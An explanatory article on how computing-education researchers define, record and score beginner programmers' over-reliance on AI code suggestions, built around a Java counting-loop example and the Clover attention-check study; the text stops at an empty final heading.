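# How researchers measure whether beginner programmers over-rely on AI coding suggestions

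## What counts as over-reliance when a beginner accepts a suggestion

In research on programming education, over-reliance means using AI output that the student should have rejected or checked first. Teachers care about it because students learn to program largely by writing many small programs, and AI assistants can now write those programs for them. Researchers record students using an assistant, classify each piece of AI output as used, rejected or partly used, and then judge which uses were mistakes. Studies differ on that last step because they use different standards for when a student should have rejected or checked the output.

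Take a student in an introductory Java course who has to count the negative numbers in a list. She has written the loop and the test, and only the line that raises the counter is missing:

```
int count = 0;
for (int n : numbers) {
    if (n < 0) {
        // the missing line goes here
    }
}
```

Suppose a beginner pauses and her editor suggests `count++;`, which correctly adds one to the counter. It could just as easily have suggested `count--;`, which subtracts one. Both lines come from *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which showed students deliberately unsuitable suggestions to see whether they noticed. The beginner can accept the line, accept and edit it, ignore it and type her own, or ask an assistant what it does. A good recording will show which of these she did, but researchers can't use it to judge whether she over-relied until they define over-reliance.

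### The tools and the students

An inline suggestion is code that an assistant displays in grey at the cursor and that the programmer can insert with one key, usually Tab. GitHub Copilot is the best-known assistant of this kind. Clover, a research tool that Hutchison and colleagues built to resemble Copilot, automatically displays a single line whenever the student pauses while typing. Working developers often reject suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a finding that Copilot users rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw.

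To use code from a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, a student types a request, then copies the code from the response, clicks a button to insert it, or retypes it. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats both the request and the use of the response as places where reliance can happen. A student who pastes in the whole exercise has delegated more than one who asks what `++` does, regardless of how either uses the answer.

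A coding agent edits files, runs commands and carries out many steps from one instruction. If the student tells it to write the counting program and make the tests pass, she may never decide separately whether to accept the counter line. Research on beginners has mostly not covered this situation. *AgentForge* (2026) notes that earlier work studied novices more on isolated programming tasks than in realistic software development.

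"Novice" in these studies usually means a student in a first or second university programming course (CS1 or CS2), but the labels are inexact. Hutchison and colleagues call their participants CS1 students although the course was the second in its sequence. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026), in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, recruited from CS1 at one university and CS2 at another, after syllabi and faculty there suggested that the students had similar ability. A beginner at programming may also be a beginner with the tool. In the Gardella study, only three of the 27 students had used an assistant made for coding, though 24 had tried a general chatbot. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites earlier lab work in which first-time Copilot users over-relied more than experienced ones, so a study whose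 participants are all new to both programming and the tool cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of inexperience.

### Three definitions

Under the outcome definition, a student over-relies when she accepts wrong advice, regardless of how carefully she checked it. Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) used this definition in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*. Their students predicted what short Python programs would print, and a chatbot recommended an answer to each problem. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong, and following one of these counted as over-reliance. By this definition, a student who accepts `count--` in the counting loop over-relies, while one who accepts `count++` does not, even if she accepts it without reading it.

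Under this definition, anyone can settle a case by checking the code. But Pitts and colleagues describe over-reliance as accepting flawed guidance "without sufficient verification", while their score treats a student who checked carefully and still missed the flaw the same as one who never looked. It can also be hard to classify a suggestion as right or wrong. Hutchison and colleagues call their planted lines "inconsistent" with the student's goal rather than "incorrect" because later edits could still produce a working program. For example, a student who accepts `count--` and flips the sign before printing gets the right total.

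Under the process definition, beginners over-rely when they accept code without reading or testing it, whether or not the code is right. Hutchison and colleagues take a similar view when they describe users who default to fast thinking and don't evaluate whether a suggestion is correct. By this definition, the student over-relied when she pressed Tab on `count++` before she could have read it. Gardella and colleagues note how much this differs from the outcome definition. Researchers often describe people as over-reliant when they take large amounts of generated code without reading or editing it, because of the risk of a bad result. But under theories of trust in automation, the same behaviour might be appropriate if the code did exactly what the person needed.

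A study that uses the process definition has to say in advance what counts as a check, which is difficult to decide. A programmer might read a suggestion before accepting it, or accept it first and then run the tests, which may be quicker because the change is easy to undo. Some checks are poor. *User Misconceptions* describes programmers who validate code only by asking the model that wrote it for an explanation, which can also be wrong.

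Under the learning definition, a student over-relies when she lets the AI do the work that the exercise is meant to teach her to do. Jin and colleagues contrast research on critical thinking, which examines whether learners can spot inaccurate output, with research on self-regulation, which examines how learners set goals and monitor their own progress. They adopt the self-regulation view, in which learners over-rely when they lose agency over their learning and engage ineffectively with the material. Their codebook (the written list of categories for labelling behaviour) therefore puts a student who types out the chatbot's code character by character in the same passive category as one who pastes it.

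A student who accepts `count++` during a week on counters has skipped what she came to practise, however carefully she reads the suggestion. She loses almost nothing by accepting it if she mastered counters a month ago and is now learning to read numbers from a file. Jin and colleagues allow for this by recording, for each piece of knowledge, whether the student has already mastered it and whether it is central to the lesson.

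This definition implies that a student who did not write the line learned less. That may be false in some cases, since people also learn from reading good examples. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) draws a related conclusion about essays: scoring acceptance against correctness suits decision aids with checkable answers, but reliance on generative AI is better described as a set of behaviour patterns with different consequences for learning. Programming exercises don't fit neatly into either category, because the code has a checkable answer but the student is also there to learn.

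Small changes to the loop example are enough to make the definitions disagree:

| What happens | Outcome | Process | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on counters. She presses Tab on `count++` without reading it. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lesson on counters. She reads `count++`, runs the tests and keeps it. | No | No | Yes |
| Lesson on counters. She reads `count--`, traces the loop by hand, makes a slip and keeps it. | Yes | No | Arguable |
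| Lesson on files, counters long since mastered. She presses Tab on `count++` without reading it. | No | Yes | No |

Many beginners are like the student who traces `count--` and still gets it wrong. The outcome definition labels her over-reliant even though she checked the code. Pitts and colleagues themselves note that learners often lack the expertise to detect subtle errors, so in her case "over-reliance" may just mean that she doesn't know the material yet.

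All three definitions concern something the student does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining reliance as an action rather than a feeling or an attitude, so a survey of trust does not measure it. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a systematic review of harms in computing education, cites a survey in which 47% of 253 respondents trusted AI output and 16% distrusted it. The review treats both groups as at risk of misjudging when to use the tool, but the percentages do not show how many accepted output they should have rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish a single failure of judgement from overdependence, a longer pattern of letting the system replace one's own thinking and learning. A one-hour lab session can detect a single failure but is too short to establish overdependence.

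### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms come from research on people who work beside automatic systems, such as pilots and plant operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or under-use "disuse". They traced disuse largely to alarms that go off falsely. (They had a further term, "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for the people left doing the rest of it.)

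Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, scored misuse and disuse as probabilities of error. Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half the slides contained one. Participants received a computer aid's verdict before giving each answer. Misuse was the probability that a participant erred when the aid was wrong (0.27), and disuse was the probability of erring when the aid was right (0.13). Participants were therefore more likely to follow a wrong verdict than to reject a correct one.

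In related experiments, participants gave their own answers before seeing the aid's. They later chose whether to stake a small reward on their own answers or on the aid's, and 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate still chose their own. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that it matters whether people answer before they see the aid's answer. An inline suggestion typically appears before the student has decided what to write.

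Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference partly to automation bias, a concept they take from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. It means using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is a mental shortcut, so it belongs with the process definition. The shortcut often gives the right answer, and in those cases the outcome doesn't show that someone used it.

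"Compliance" and "reliance" have a narrower origin in the study of alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguished them as two responses to a warning system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, describes compliance as the tendency to perform an action that an alert cues, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. Someone who leaves the building when the smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, while someone who stays in bed because it is silent is relying on it. The two responses are not wholly separate in practice. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), students steered a moving target while an alarm monitored a gauge, and an alarm prone to false alerts weakened both responses.

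Strictly speaking, pressing Tab to accept `count++` is compliance, the word Gardella and colleagues use in their study of novices' trust and performance. Strict reliance would be leaving a faulty line alone because the editor has not underlined it. Most education researchers call both "reliance", which does little harm as long as everyone remembers that "compliance" is a neutral term. A count of accepted suggestions measures only compliance. To measure over-reliance, researchers also need to know whether the code was right, whether the student checked it, or what she was there to learn.

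### The four-cell table

For the outcome definition, the added information is a verdict on each suggestion. Crossing that verdict with the student's decision gives four cells:

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right (`count++`) | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Suggestion is wrong (`count--`) | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Some papers use other names for the same four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on pricing used cars with AI advice, uses the terms correct adherence (accepting right advice), detrimental adherence (accepting wrong advice), corrective overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental overriding (rejecting right advice). Most reliance scores are proportions of these cells.

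The table leaves out what the student would have done alone. If she was already typing `count++` when the same text appeared in grey, pressing Tab only saves her a few keystrokes, but it still counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Ten used the simple table, and another ten used a stricter scheme that also records the person's first answer and scores only the cases where either that answer or the advice was correct, but not both. Twenty of the 22 had people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. That is easy to arrange for a multiple-choice question but awkward for an inline suggestion, which appears before the student has given her own answer.

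The table is also harder to apply to code than to yes-or-no tasks, where rejecting wrong advice leaves the right answer. A programmer can reject `count--` and write `count + 1;`, which does not compile in Java, and her choice still counts as appropriate reliance in the table. Pitts and colleagues score the correctness of the final answer separately. The table has no cell for a student who accepts `count--` and immediately changes it to `count++`, so researchers in each study have to decide how to classify her.

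### How the worry reached programming courses

Computing educators raised concerns about over-reliance before there was much data on it. *Programming Is Hard*, a position paper by Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2022), urged teachers to respond quickly to code-writing models. It cited an evaluation in which Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot, outscored almost 80% of the students in an introductory course on exam questions. A short section repeated the warning from Codex's developers that over-reliance was a key risk. It added that novices who were used to automatic solutions might not read the problem statement carefully, or at all, and so might not think through the steps of a solution.

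Becker and colleagues mix all three definitions of over-reliance. They worry that code will look right but fail, that students will not read it, and that students will miss out on practice. The worry about failing code is the most dated. Becker and colleagues could cite an analysis of another model, AlphaCode, in which 11% of the Python solutions contained syntax errors, but Gardella and colleagues now describe assistants as very reliable on the simple tasks that novices do. A student who accepts every suggestion on such tasks will seldom accept a wrong one. A study that measures over-reliance only by how often students accept naturally occurring errors may therefore find almost none, however little the students read or learn.

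### Choosing before the first session

A researcher has to choose a definition before collecting data, because much of the evidence cannot be recovered later. A log that only counts Tab presses is not enough for any of the three definitions. The outcome definition requires the exact text of every suggestion, a judgment of whether each was correct and, with today's assistants, probably planted errors as well. The process definition requires a record of what happened around the acceptance, including how long the suggestion was on screen, what the student edited, when she ran the program, and perhaps where she looked. To study learning, the researcher must know what the exercise was supposed to teach and what the student could already do, and must test her afterwards without the AI. Gardella and colleagues did no such testing, so they make no claim about learning.

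## Recording a programming session

Suppose the student with the unfinished counting loop asks a chat assistant for help. It replies with a short explanation and four lines of code:

```
if (n < 0) {
    count++;
    System.out.println("Found " + n);
}
```

She reads the answer and, because she already has the first and last lines, types only the middle two into her editor. She runs the program, sees a "Found" message for every negative number, and deletes the line that prints it. Her submitted file contains `count++;` but doesn't show where it came from. A researcher can find out only if the session was recorded, and each kind of recording covers a different part of the session.

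| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The edits, the run and the deletion, with times | Where the two lines came from, unless it also logs the chat |
| Keystrokes | Every character she typed, her slips and her pauses | The answer she was copying, and what she did while pausing |
| Screen recording | The answer on screen, the typing, the run and the deletion | Which parts she read, and why she deleted the line |
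| Chat history | Her request and the full answer, usually with times | Everything she did in the editor |
| Think-aloud speech | Her reason for deleting the line, if she gives one | Anything she doesn't put into words |
| Eye tracking | Whether she looked at the explanation, and how often she looked back while typing | Whether she understood it |

How much a log captures depends on how often it saves the code. Edwards, Hart and Shrestha (2023), in *Review of CSEDM Data and Introduction of Two Public CS1 Keystroke Datasets*, sort programming data into four levels: submissions; runs, compilations and saves; edits to a line; and single keystrokes. Suppose a student adds a print statement, runs the program once and deletes the statement before submitting. A log of submissions would contain no trace of it. A log of runs would contain it once, without showing whether she typed or pasted it. In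 the two datasets that Edwards and colleagues released, students eventually deleted 58% of the characters they entered.

Retyping a solution from elsewhere can leave a trace in the keystroke log. Edwards and colleagues describe a method that plots, after each keystroke, how far the current code is from the final submission. A paste makes the distance drop suddenly, while a long, steady decline suggests that the student is copying a finished solution by hand. Two lines are too short for this method, because most people type code like `count++;` straight through whether or not they are copying it.

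Researchers can also compare what the student types with what the chatbot wrote. *Editrail* (Zhang, Jhou et al., 2026) combines an editor extension that logs keystrokes with a browser extension that logs ChatGPT conversations. It marks code as pasted from AI, accepted with Tab, or typed by hand but very similar to an AI answer. Twelve instructors identified AI use more accurately with these marks than with only the code and chat logs. Similarity is weak evidence of AI use for a line like `count++;`, which most correct solutions contain.

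Video removes much of this guesswork, but someone has to watch it. Beginners who are asked to think aloud may go quiet when the task gets hard, and having to explain themselves may make them check code they would otherwise have accepted. Some tools combine several sources of data. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGRITS, a plug-in that records eye movements together with actions in the editor.

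### The record of one suggestion

To score a suggestion later, a researcher needs at least eight pieces of information about it. For the chat answer they might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Student | Participant 17 |
| Task | Count the negative numbers |
| Time shown | 10:12:05 |
| Text shown | The explanation and all four lines |
| Action | Retyped two lines |
| Time of action | 10:12:41, the first matching keystroke |
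| Code before | The loop with its line missing |
| Code after | The loop with both new lines |

Someone can use the suggestion's text to judge afterwards whether it was right, and the difference between the two times gives a dwell time of 36 seconds. Saving the code again at the end of the task is also useful, because the student soon deletes one of the lines she took.

Researchers need to record the suggestions a student doesn't use in the same detail as the ones she does. Suppose two students each accept ten inline suggestions, but one saw 12 and the other saw 50. Their acceptance rates are 83% and 20%, but a log of acceptances alone would show ten for each. It would also leave the "rejects" column of the four-cell table empty, so a researcher couldn't count under-reliance or the wrong suggestions that a student sensibly rejected. Clover logs an event whenever a suggestion appears, and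 the 66,329 industry logs used in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* include every rejected suggestion with the code around it.

How long a suggestion was on screen also matters for rejections. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, based on pilot studies. Someone who rejects a suggestion that quickly has not evaluated it, even if the suggestion was wrong.

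### Aligning logs, video and chat

A log usually stamps events with the computer's clock time, while a video's timestamps start at zero when recording begins. To align them, a researcher finds an action that appears in both. If the log records a program run at 10:14:32 and the video shows it 6 minutes 12 seconds in, the video began at 10:08:20. The researcher can then compare another action near the end to see whether the two clocks have drifted apart. Chat messages need the same check if their times come from a different machine.

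Even when the clocks match, it may be unclear which answer led to which edit. In *RECAP*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an extension for the editor VS Code that saves Copilot conversations and a hidden history of the student's files. It takes a snapshot at every save. Between saves, it takes one when the student stops editing for five seconds, or after 30 seconds at most. The saved conversations include the exact code Copilot proposed for each file. RECAP compares that code with the student's edits over the next five minutes, allowing for small differences. It flags an unmatched edit as probably coming from elsewhere if a lot of text appears at once or the implied typing speed exceeds 100 words a minute.

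These cut-offs affect who gets credit for the code. If the student thinks about the answer for six minutes and then types it at normal speed, RECAP will attribute the lines to her. If she types the printing line and deletes it a few seconds later without saving, it may not appear in any snapshot.

The combined timeline can show things that neither source shows alone. One student in He and colleagues' study pasted the same error message into the chat three times in 11 minutes. Each fix removed the immediate problem but led back to the original error. The chat history alone would show the repeated requests, but not what each fix did to the code.

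### The CodeWhisperer study

Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) used video to decide what to log in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, a study of Amazon's assistant for inline suggestions. Ten computer science undergraduates who had never used CodeWhisperer recorded their screens while working on six Python tasks. After an introduction to the tool, they worked at their own pace in two two-hour sessions separated by lunch. The tasks progressed from basic Python to file manipulation and then to operating-system work such as renaming files by date.

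The first author labelled three recordings and revisited them whenever a new label came up. The team discussed the labels and repeated the process on more recordings until they judged the list complete. Their codebook has 26 events, three for what CodeWhisperer does and 23 for what participants do. The participant events include accepting a suggestion outright, typing something similar by hand, cycling through alternatives and running the program.

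CodeWatcher, a logging plug-in for VS Code, is based on the codebook but covers much less. As Basha and colleagues describe it, CodeWatcher logs eight kinds of event: opening a file, leaving it, switching away from the editor, returning, copying, pasting, deleting and inserting. It logs an insertion only when more than three characters arrive at once, which filters out ordinary typing. It doesn't log when a suggestion appears or a program runs, so the log can't show slow accepts, which the team had labelled in the videos. If the student in the counting episode had her chat open in a browser, CodeWatcher would record her leaving the editor, returning and deleting a line, but not adding that line.

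Basha and colleagues tested the plug-in in 150 trials with two users. In the scenarios for which they report scores, it recorded every event, but it also recorded a few window switches that hadn't happened. This is good evidence that CodeWatcher logs what it was designed to log. Working out authorship from these logs is harder. When tried on three developers, a script that compared final code with logged insertions had a precision of 77% and a recall of 41.5%, so it missed more than half of what it should have found.

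Ten new participants then did the CodeWhisperer tasks with CodeWatcher running instead of a screen recorder. Nine were graduate students and one was an undergraduate, so they were probably more experienced than the first group, and they were certainly not typical beginners. Javahar and colleagues found four patterns in their logs:

- Participants accepted the end of a line and then refined it, often deleting letter by letter.
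- They wrote comments as instructions to CodeWhisperer, such as `# get the current working directory`, and later removed them.
- They accepted text that they didn't want because its structure was close to what they did want. One accepted a whole sentence about printing a favourite colour, deleted more than half and finished it differently.
- They left the editor, perhaps to consult another source. The log shows only that they left, and Javahar and colleagues allow that they may have been resting or thinking.

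The team also checked how many inserted lines survived into the submitted files:

| Tasks | Code lines inserted | Code lines kept | Comment lines inserted | Comment lines kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python | 613 | 237 (38.7%) | 89 | 34 (38.2%) |
| File manipulation | 452 | 260 (57.5%) | 71 | 41 (57.7%) |
| Operating system | 487 | 314 (64.5%) | 100 | 88 (88.0%) |

These are fractions of the lines that participants inserted, so they leave out suggestions that participants saw and ignored. Javahar and colleagues suggest that retention rose because the tasks got harder and because participants came to trust the tool. The study can't separate these explanations, since participants gained practice as the tasks got harder. Some participants also have no recorded events for a task, either because they ignored CodeWhisperer or because logging failed. One participant has the same eleven event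 counts for the file and operating-system tasks, which looks like a copying error.

### Conditions that change behaviour

Javahar and colleagues paid participants 25 Canadian dollars a session, with no grade at stake. In *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction* (2026), students in a second programming course used a logged chat assistant during graded labs, with teaching assistants in the room. A grade gives students a reason to check their code, but also to take the quickest answer that works. Some students will ask the teaching assistant instead of the chatbot.

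Hutchison and colleagues offered extra credit, gave students a 15-minute warm-up and set a 60-minute limit for the task. Without a warm-up, students may accept some early suggestions only to find out what Tab does. A tight time limit may discourage them from reading suggestions. Students in this study could also run tests and see which ones passed. Without tests, students who accept a line before checking it would have to check it later by reading it or making up their own inputs. Researchers who report an acceptance rate should therefore also report these conditions.

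Intrusive recording can also shrink the sample. Edwards and colleagues collected two datasets. For one, students only had to sign a consent form, and 505 took part, 74% of those eligible. For the other, software periodically interrupted students to ask whether they were working, and only 44 took part.

### AI use outside the recording

He and colleagues recorded code edits from 41 students on a two-week project but chat data from only 29, because the others used AI outside Copilot's chat window. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), 166 students were enrolled but only 71 sent the five or more prompts needed for inclusion. Some of the rest may have avoided AI and others may have used another chatbot, but researchers can't tell which from the course's chat logs. Researchers should therefore treat a missing chat history as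 missing data rather than zero use.

If the student in the counting episode reads the answer on her phone, even a screen recording shows only a pause followed by two lines of typing. Zhang and colleagues say their tracking is "not intended to be foolproof". Eight of the 27 instructors they surveyed banned AI in introductory courses, which may make the problem worse, because a student who is breaking a ban has good reason to use a device that nobody is recording. A supervised lab can limit this, but it is a less natural setting. Researchers can also ask students afterwards what else they used, if they can promise that the answer won't affect a grade.

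### Consent and privacy

Edwards and colleagues told students about data collection at the start of the course and made participation in the research voluntary. They kept instructors from seeing the logs or learning who had taken part, and replaced identifiers with scrambled codes before uploading anything.

Students who consent to being recorded can still forget about it. Edwards and colleagues mention one who apparently forgot and plagiarised while the logger was running. They also found a video-meeting invitation, with a link that still worked, that a student had pasted and then deleted. Keystroke logs keep text that students delete from their files. Before releasing their data, they searched the final and deleted text for names and student numbers. Two researchers then reviewed what remained and found further problems in about 10 of 4,430 submissions. Screen recordings are harder to clean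 because a notification or an open email can appear anywhere on the screen.

### Shared formats and tools

ProgSnap2 is a proposed common format for events, code snapshots and the information needed to interpret them. SPLICE, a group that develops standards for computing education, describes a trial on its *ProgSnap2* page in which researchers converted five datasets to the format and ran the same analysis script on each. Privacy rules kept the people who wrote the script from accessing three of the datasets, so a common format can let researchers analyze data together without sharing it. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) still describes ProgSnap2 as a standard for use across institutions.

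The format is poorly suited to keystroke data. Edwards and colleagues note that it assumes a full snapshot of the code at every event, which would produce enormous files at several keystrokes a second. They instead stored the individual changes and supplied a program that rebuilds the code as it stood at any moment.

*KOALA* (Karol, Artser and colleagues, 2025), a logging plug-in for JetBrains programming editors, can convert its data to the ProgSnap2 format. It follows the design of *TaskTracker-tool* (2020), which saved the code after every changed character, but only in a file created for the task. KOALA lets researchers choose which files to track, how often to save them and whether to switch off features such as code completion. It collects nothing until the student consents. In a trial with 28 students, it recorded over 127,000 code snapshots and 585,000 actions.

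KOALA can also collect files that other plug-ins produce, so a researcher could include an AI assistant's log. *Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints* (2025) used KOALA to record 960 requests for text hints and 453 for code hints alongside students' keystrokes and program runs. Researchers studying inline suggestions will probably have to define their own events for a suggestion appearing, being accepted or being ignored, because the latest ProgSnap2 draft on SPLICE's page dates from December 2020, before Copilot's release.

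## Scoring inline suggestions from activity logs

Before researchers can compute an acceptance rate from an activity log, they have to decide which of the logged events amount to accepting a suggestion. Hutchison and colleagues worked out rules for Clover, drawing on behaviours that earlier researchers had described under a variety of names. Suppose Clover shows `count++;` to the student with the unfinished counting loop. Her response falls into one of five categories:

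| What she does | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Presses Tab and leaves the line alone | Tab accept | Accepted |
| Types out `count++;` by hand while it is on screen | Slow accept | Accepted |
| Presses Tab, then immediately changes part of the line | Accept then modify | Rejected |
| Presses Tab, then immediately deletes the line | Accept then delete | Rejected |
| Types something else, clicks elsewhere or runs the program | Ignore | Rejected |

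The most debatable of these is "accept then modify". A student who presses Tab on `count++;` and then renames the variable has used nearly all of the suggestion, but she gets the same score as someone who ignored it. Hutchison and colleagues treat such edits as partial rejection, but their score has no value for partial use.

They also treat slow accepts differently. In a slow accept, the student's typing must match the suggestion exactly. Researchers first noticed this behavior while observing students with Copilot. Clover logged 71 slow accepts. In 53 of them the student changed the line as soon as she finished typing it, and in another 10 she typed the beginning and pressed Tab for the rest. (Hutchison and colleagues say that these two variants make up 75% of slow accepts, but that figure covers only the 53. The two together make up 89%.) All 71 count as accepted, although the same change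 to a line accepted with Tab would count as a rejection. Slow accepts are rare enough that this barely affects the totals.

### The formulas

From these categories Hutchison and colleagues compute four main measures for each student:

```
acceptance rate   = (tab accepts + slow accepts) / suggestions shown

rejection rate    = (accept-then-modify + accept-then-delete + ignore)
                    / suggestions shown

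dwell time        = time of first action - time the suggestion appeared

failed-check rate = attention checks accepted / attention checks shown
```

Some researchers average dwell time over every suggestion shown, including ignored ones. They also report a tab-accept rate, which is the acceptance rate excluding slow accepts.

An attention check is a deliberately unsuitable line, such as `count--;` when the student needs `count++;`. The student fails the check if she accepts the line under the rules above. If she presses Tab and immediately corrects the line, she passes, because Clover scores the edit as a rejection. She also passes even if she never saw the line. But if she keeps it, runs the tests, sees a wrong total and fixes it a minute later, she has probably failed, even though she caught the mistake. Hutchison and colleagues don't state how soon an edit must come to count as immediate.

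### One set of averages, three acceptance rates

On average, each student in the study accepted 18.4 suggestions (17.1 with Tab and 1.3 by typing), accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. If those categories cover everything Clover displayed, the average student saw 73.0 suggestions. Her acceptance rate depends on what happens to the 17.7:

| What counts as accepting | Calculation | Rate |
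|---|---|---|
| Using the line without editing it immediately (Clover's rule) | 18.4 / 73.0 | 25% |
| The same, plus lines she modified | 36.1 / 73.0 | 49% |
| Pressing Tab, whatever she did next | 35.4 / 73.0 | 48% |

Companies tend to count Tab presses. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the programming-editor company JetBrains, defines acceptance as pressing Tab and reports that users accept about 31% of the suggestions they see. Counted the same way, the students accepted a larger share than these working developers, although Clover's 25%, which is counted differently, makes the students' rate look lower.

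All three rates for Clover are ratios of averages. This is the same as pooling everyone's suggestions, so students who saw more suggestions count for more. Suppose one student accepts 60 of 100 suggestions and another accepts 2 of 20. The pooled rate is 62 out of 120, or 52%, but the average of their individual rates (60% and 10%) is 35%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of 21 Copilot users at a large organisation by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, reports a pooled rate of 34.0% and an average individual rate of 36.5%. The gap could be wider for Clover because its users varied so much in how many suggestions they accepted. The standard deviation was 30.9, well above the mean of 18.4, so a few students must have accepted a great many.

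The calculation also assumes that no suggestion falls outside the categories. A line still on screen when the session ended might, for instance.

### When the tool changes the rate

A student's acceptance rate can change while her behaviour stays the same. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Copilot by its makers, warns that splitting each suggestion in two would probably raise the rate. If a programmer accepts one suggestion out of four, her rate is 25%. If the tool offers the accepted one as two consecutive halves and she takes both, she has accepted two out of five, or 40%, and ends up with the same code. Clover displays one line at a time, so its rates are not comparable with those of a tool that offers whole functions.

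De Moor and colleagues raised the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions. They trained a filter to predict which completions a user would reject and tested it on randomly assigned groups of JetBrains users. Acceptance rates rose by 33% for Python, 47% for Java and 48% for Kotlin, relative to the groups without the filter. Increases of that size would take a 31% rate to between 41% and 46%. The rates rose because users saw fewer suggestions that people tend to reject, not because they had become less critical.

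Rejection rates also vary because studies define rejection differently. JetBrains counts a cancellation only if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, on the grounds that these actions suggest annoyance. Typing past a suggestion doesn't count, though in Clover it is an "ignore". A beginner who often types past suggestions could therefore have a high rejection rate in Clover and a low cancellation rate in the JetBrains study.

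Even companies that make coding assistants have become wary of the acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code.

### What happened in the Clover study

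Hutchison and colleagues ran the study in four lab sections of a second introductory course, taught in Java. The instructor normally prohibits generative AI but made an exception for this lab. Of the 56 students who completed the study, the researchers excluded one whose average dwell time was three standard deviations from the mean, leaving 55. The students worked on the rainfall problem, a standard exercise that usually asks for the average of a series of readings while skipping invalid ones. Google's Gemini 3 model generated the single-line suggestions. Nobody told the students that some would be deliberately wrong, since that would have made them more cautious. The university's ethics board approved the deception.

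All 55 students ignored some suggestions. Forty-nine accepted and modified at least one, 45 accepted at least one with Tab and left it unchanged, 34 typed at least one out, and 19 accepted one and deleted it. They ran their programs between 0 and 52 times, with an average of 15.5.

Hutchison and colleagues measured task performance as the number of tests a student's program passed, out of 26. Twenty-two of the 55 students passed all of them, and the average was 10.4. Since 22 × 26 / 55 is exactly 10.4, the other 33 students must have passed virtually none. The researchers acknowledge that there were no intermediate scores and mention programs that did not compile. Their measure was therefore in practice a pass or a fail on one problem.

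They then compared the measures using Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two measures rank the students. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measures compared | rho |
|---|---|
| Tab-accept rate and failed-check rate | 0.73 |
| Tab-accept rate and average dwell time | −0.47 |
| Number of runs and average dwell time | −0.47 |
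| Average dwell time and failed-check rate | −0.26 |
| Number of runs and tests passed | 0.26 |
| Average dwell time and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Failed-check rate and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Tab-accept rate and tests passed | −0.10 |

With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations in the top three rows are well beyond that, and the rest could be due to chance.

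### Why 0.73 is partly built in

The 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks that students who press Tab a lot are not paying attention, because it partly reflects how the rates are calculated. Clover counts attention checks among the suggestions shown, so accepting one with Tab raises both the tab-accept rate and the failed-check rate. Suppose two students each see 45 ordinary suggestions and 5 checks, and each accepts 10 of the ordinary ones. If one accepts no checks and the other accepts all five, their tab-accept rates are 20% and 30%, and their failed-check rates are 0% and 100%. The second student appears to be a heavier user of Tab, even though both treated ordinary suggestions the same way. How much this contributes to the 0.73 depends on how many checks each student saw, which Hutchison and colleagues don't state.

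Researchers can remove this overlap by calculating the tab-accept rate from ordinary suggestions only. A correlation would probably remain, because students who rarely press Tab have few chances to fail a check. Ten of the 55 students either accepted no suggestions with Tab or edited every one they accepted. Unless they typed out a faulty line by hand, they also failed no checks, so they rank lowest on both measures regardless of how closely they read the suggestions.

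Researchers can better judge whether a student was telling good lines from bad by comparing her acceptance rates for ordinary suggestions and for checks. A student who accepts 80% of both is pressing Tab regardless of what the line contains. If she accepts 80% of ordinary suggestions but only 10% of checks, she is relying on the tool heavily and, by the outcome definition, quite well. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from a high tab-accept rate alone.

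The near-zero correlation with tests passed is even harder to interpret. Heavy use of Tab may neither help nor hurt on a problem like this, but a pass-or-fail score from one exercise is a coarse measure, and a student can accept a bad line and fix it before the tests matter. Passing the tests also doesn't show that she could solve the problem without Clover.

### Fast decisions

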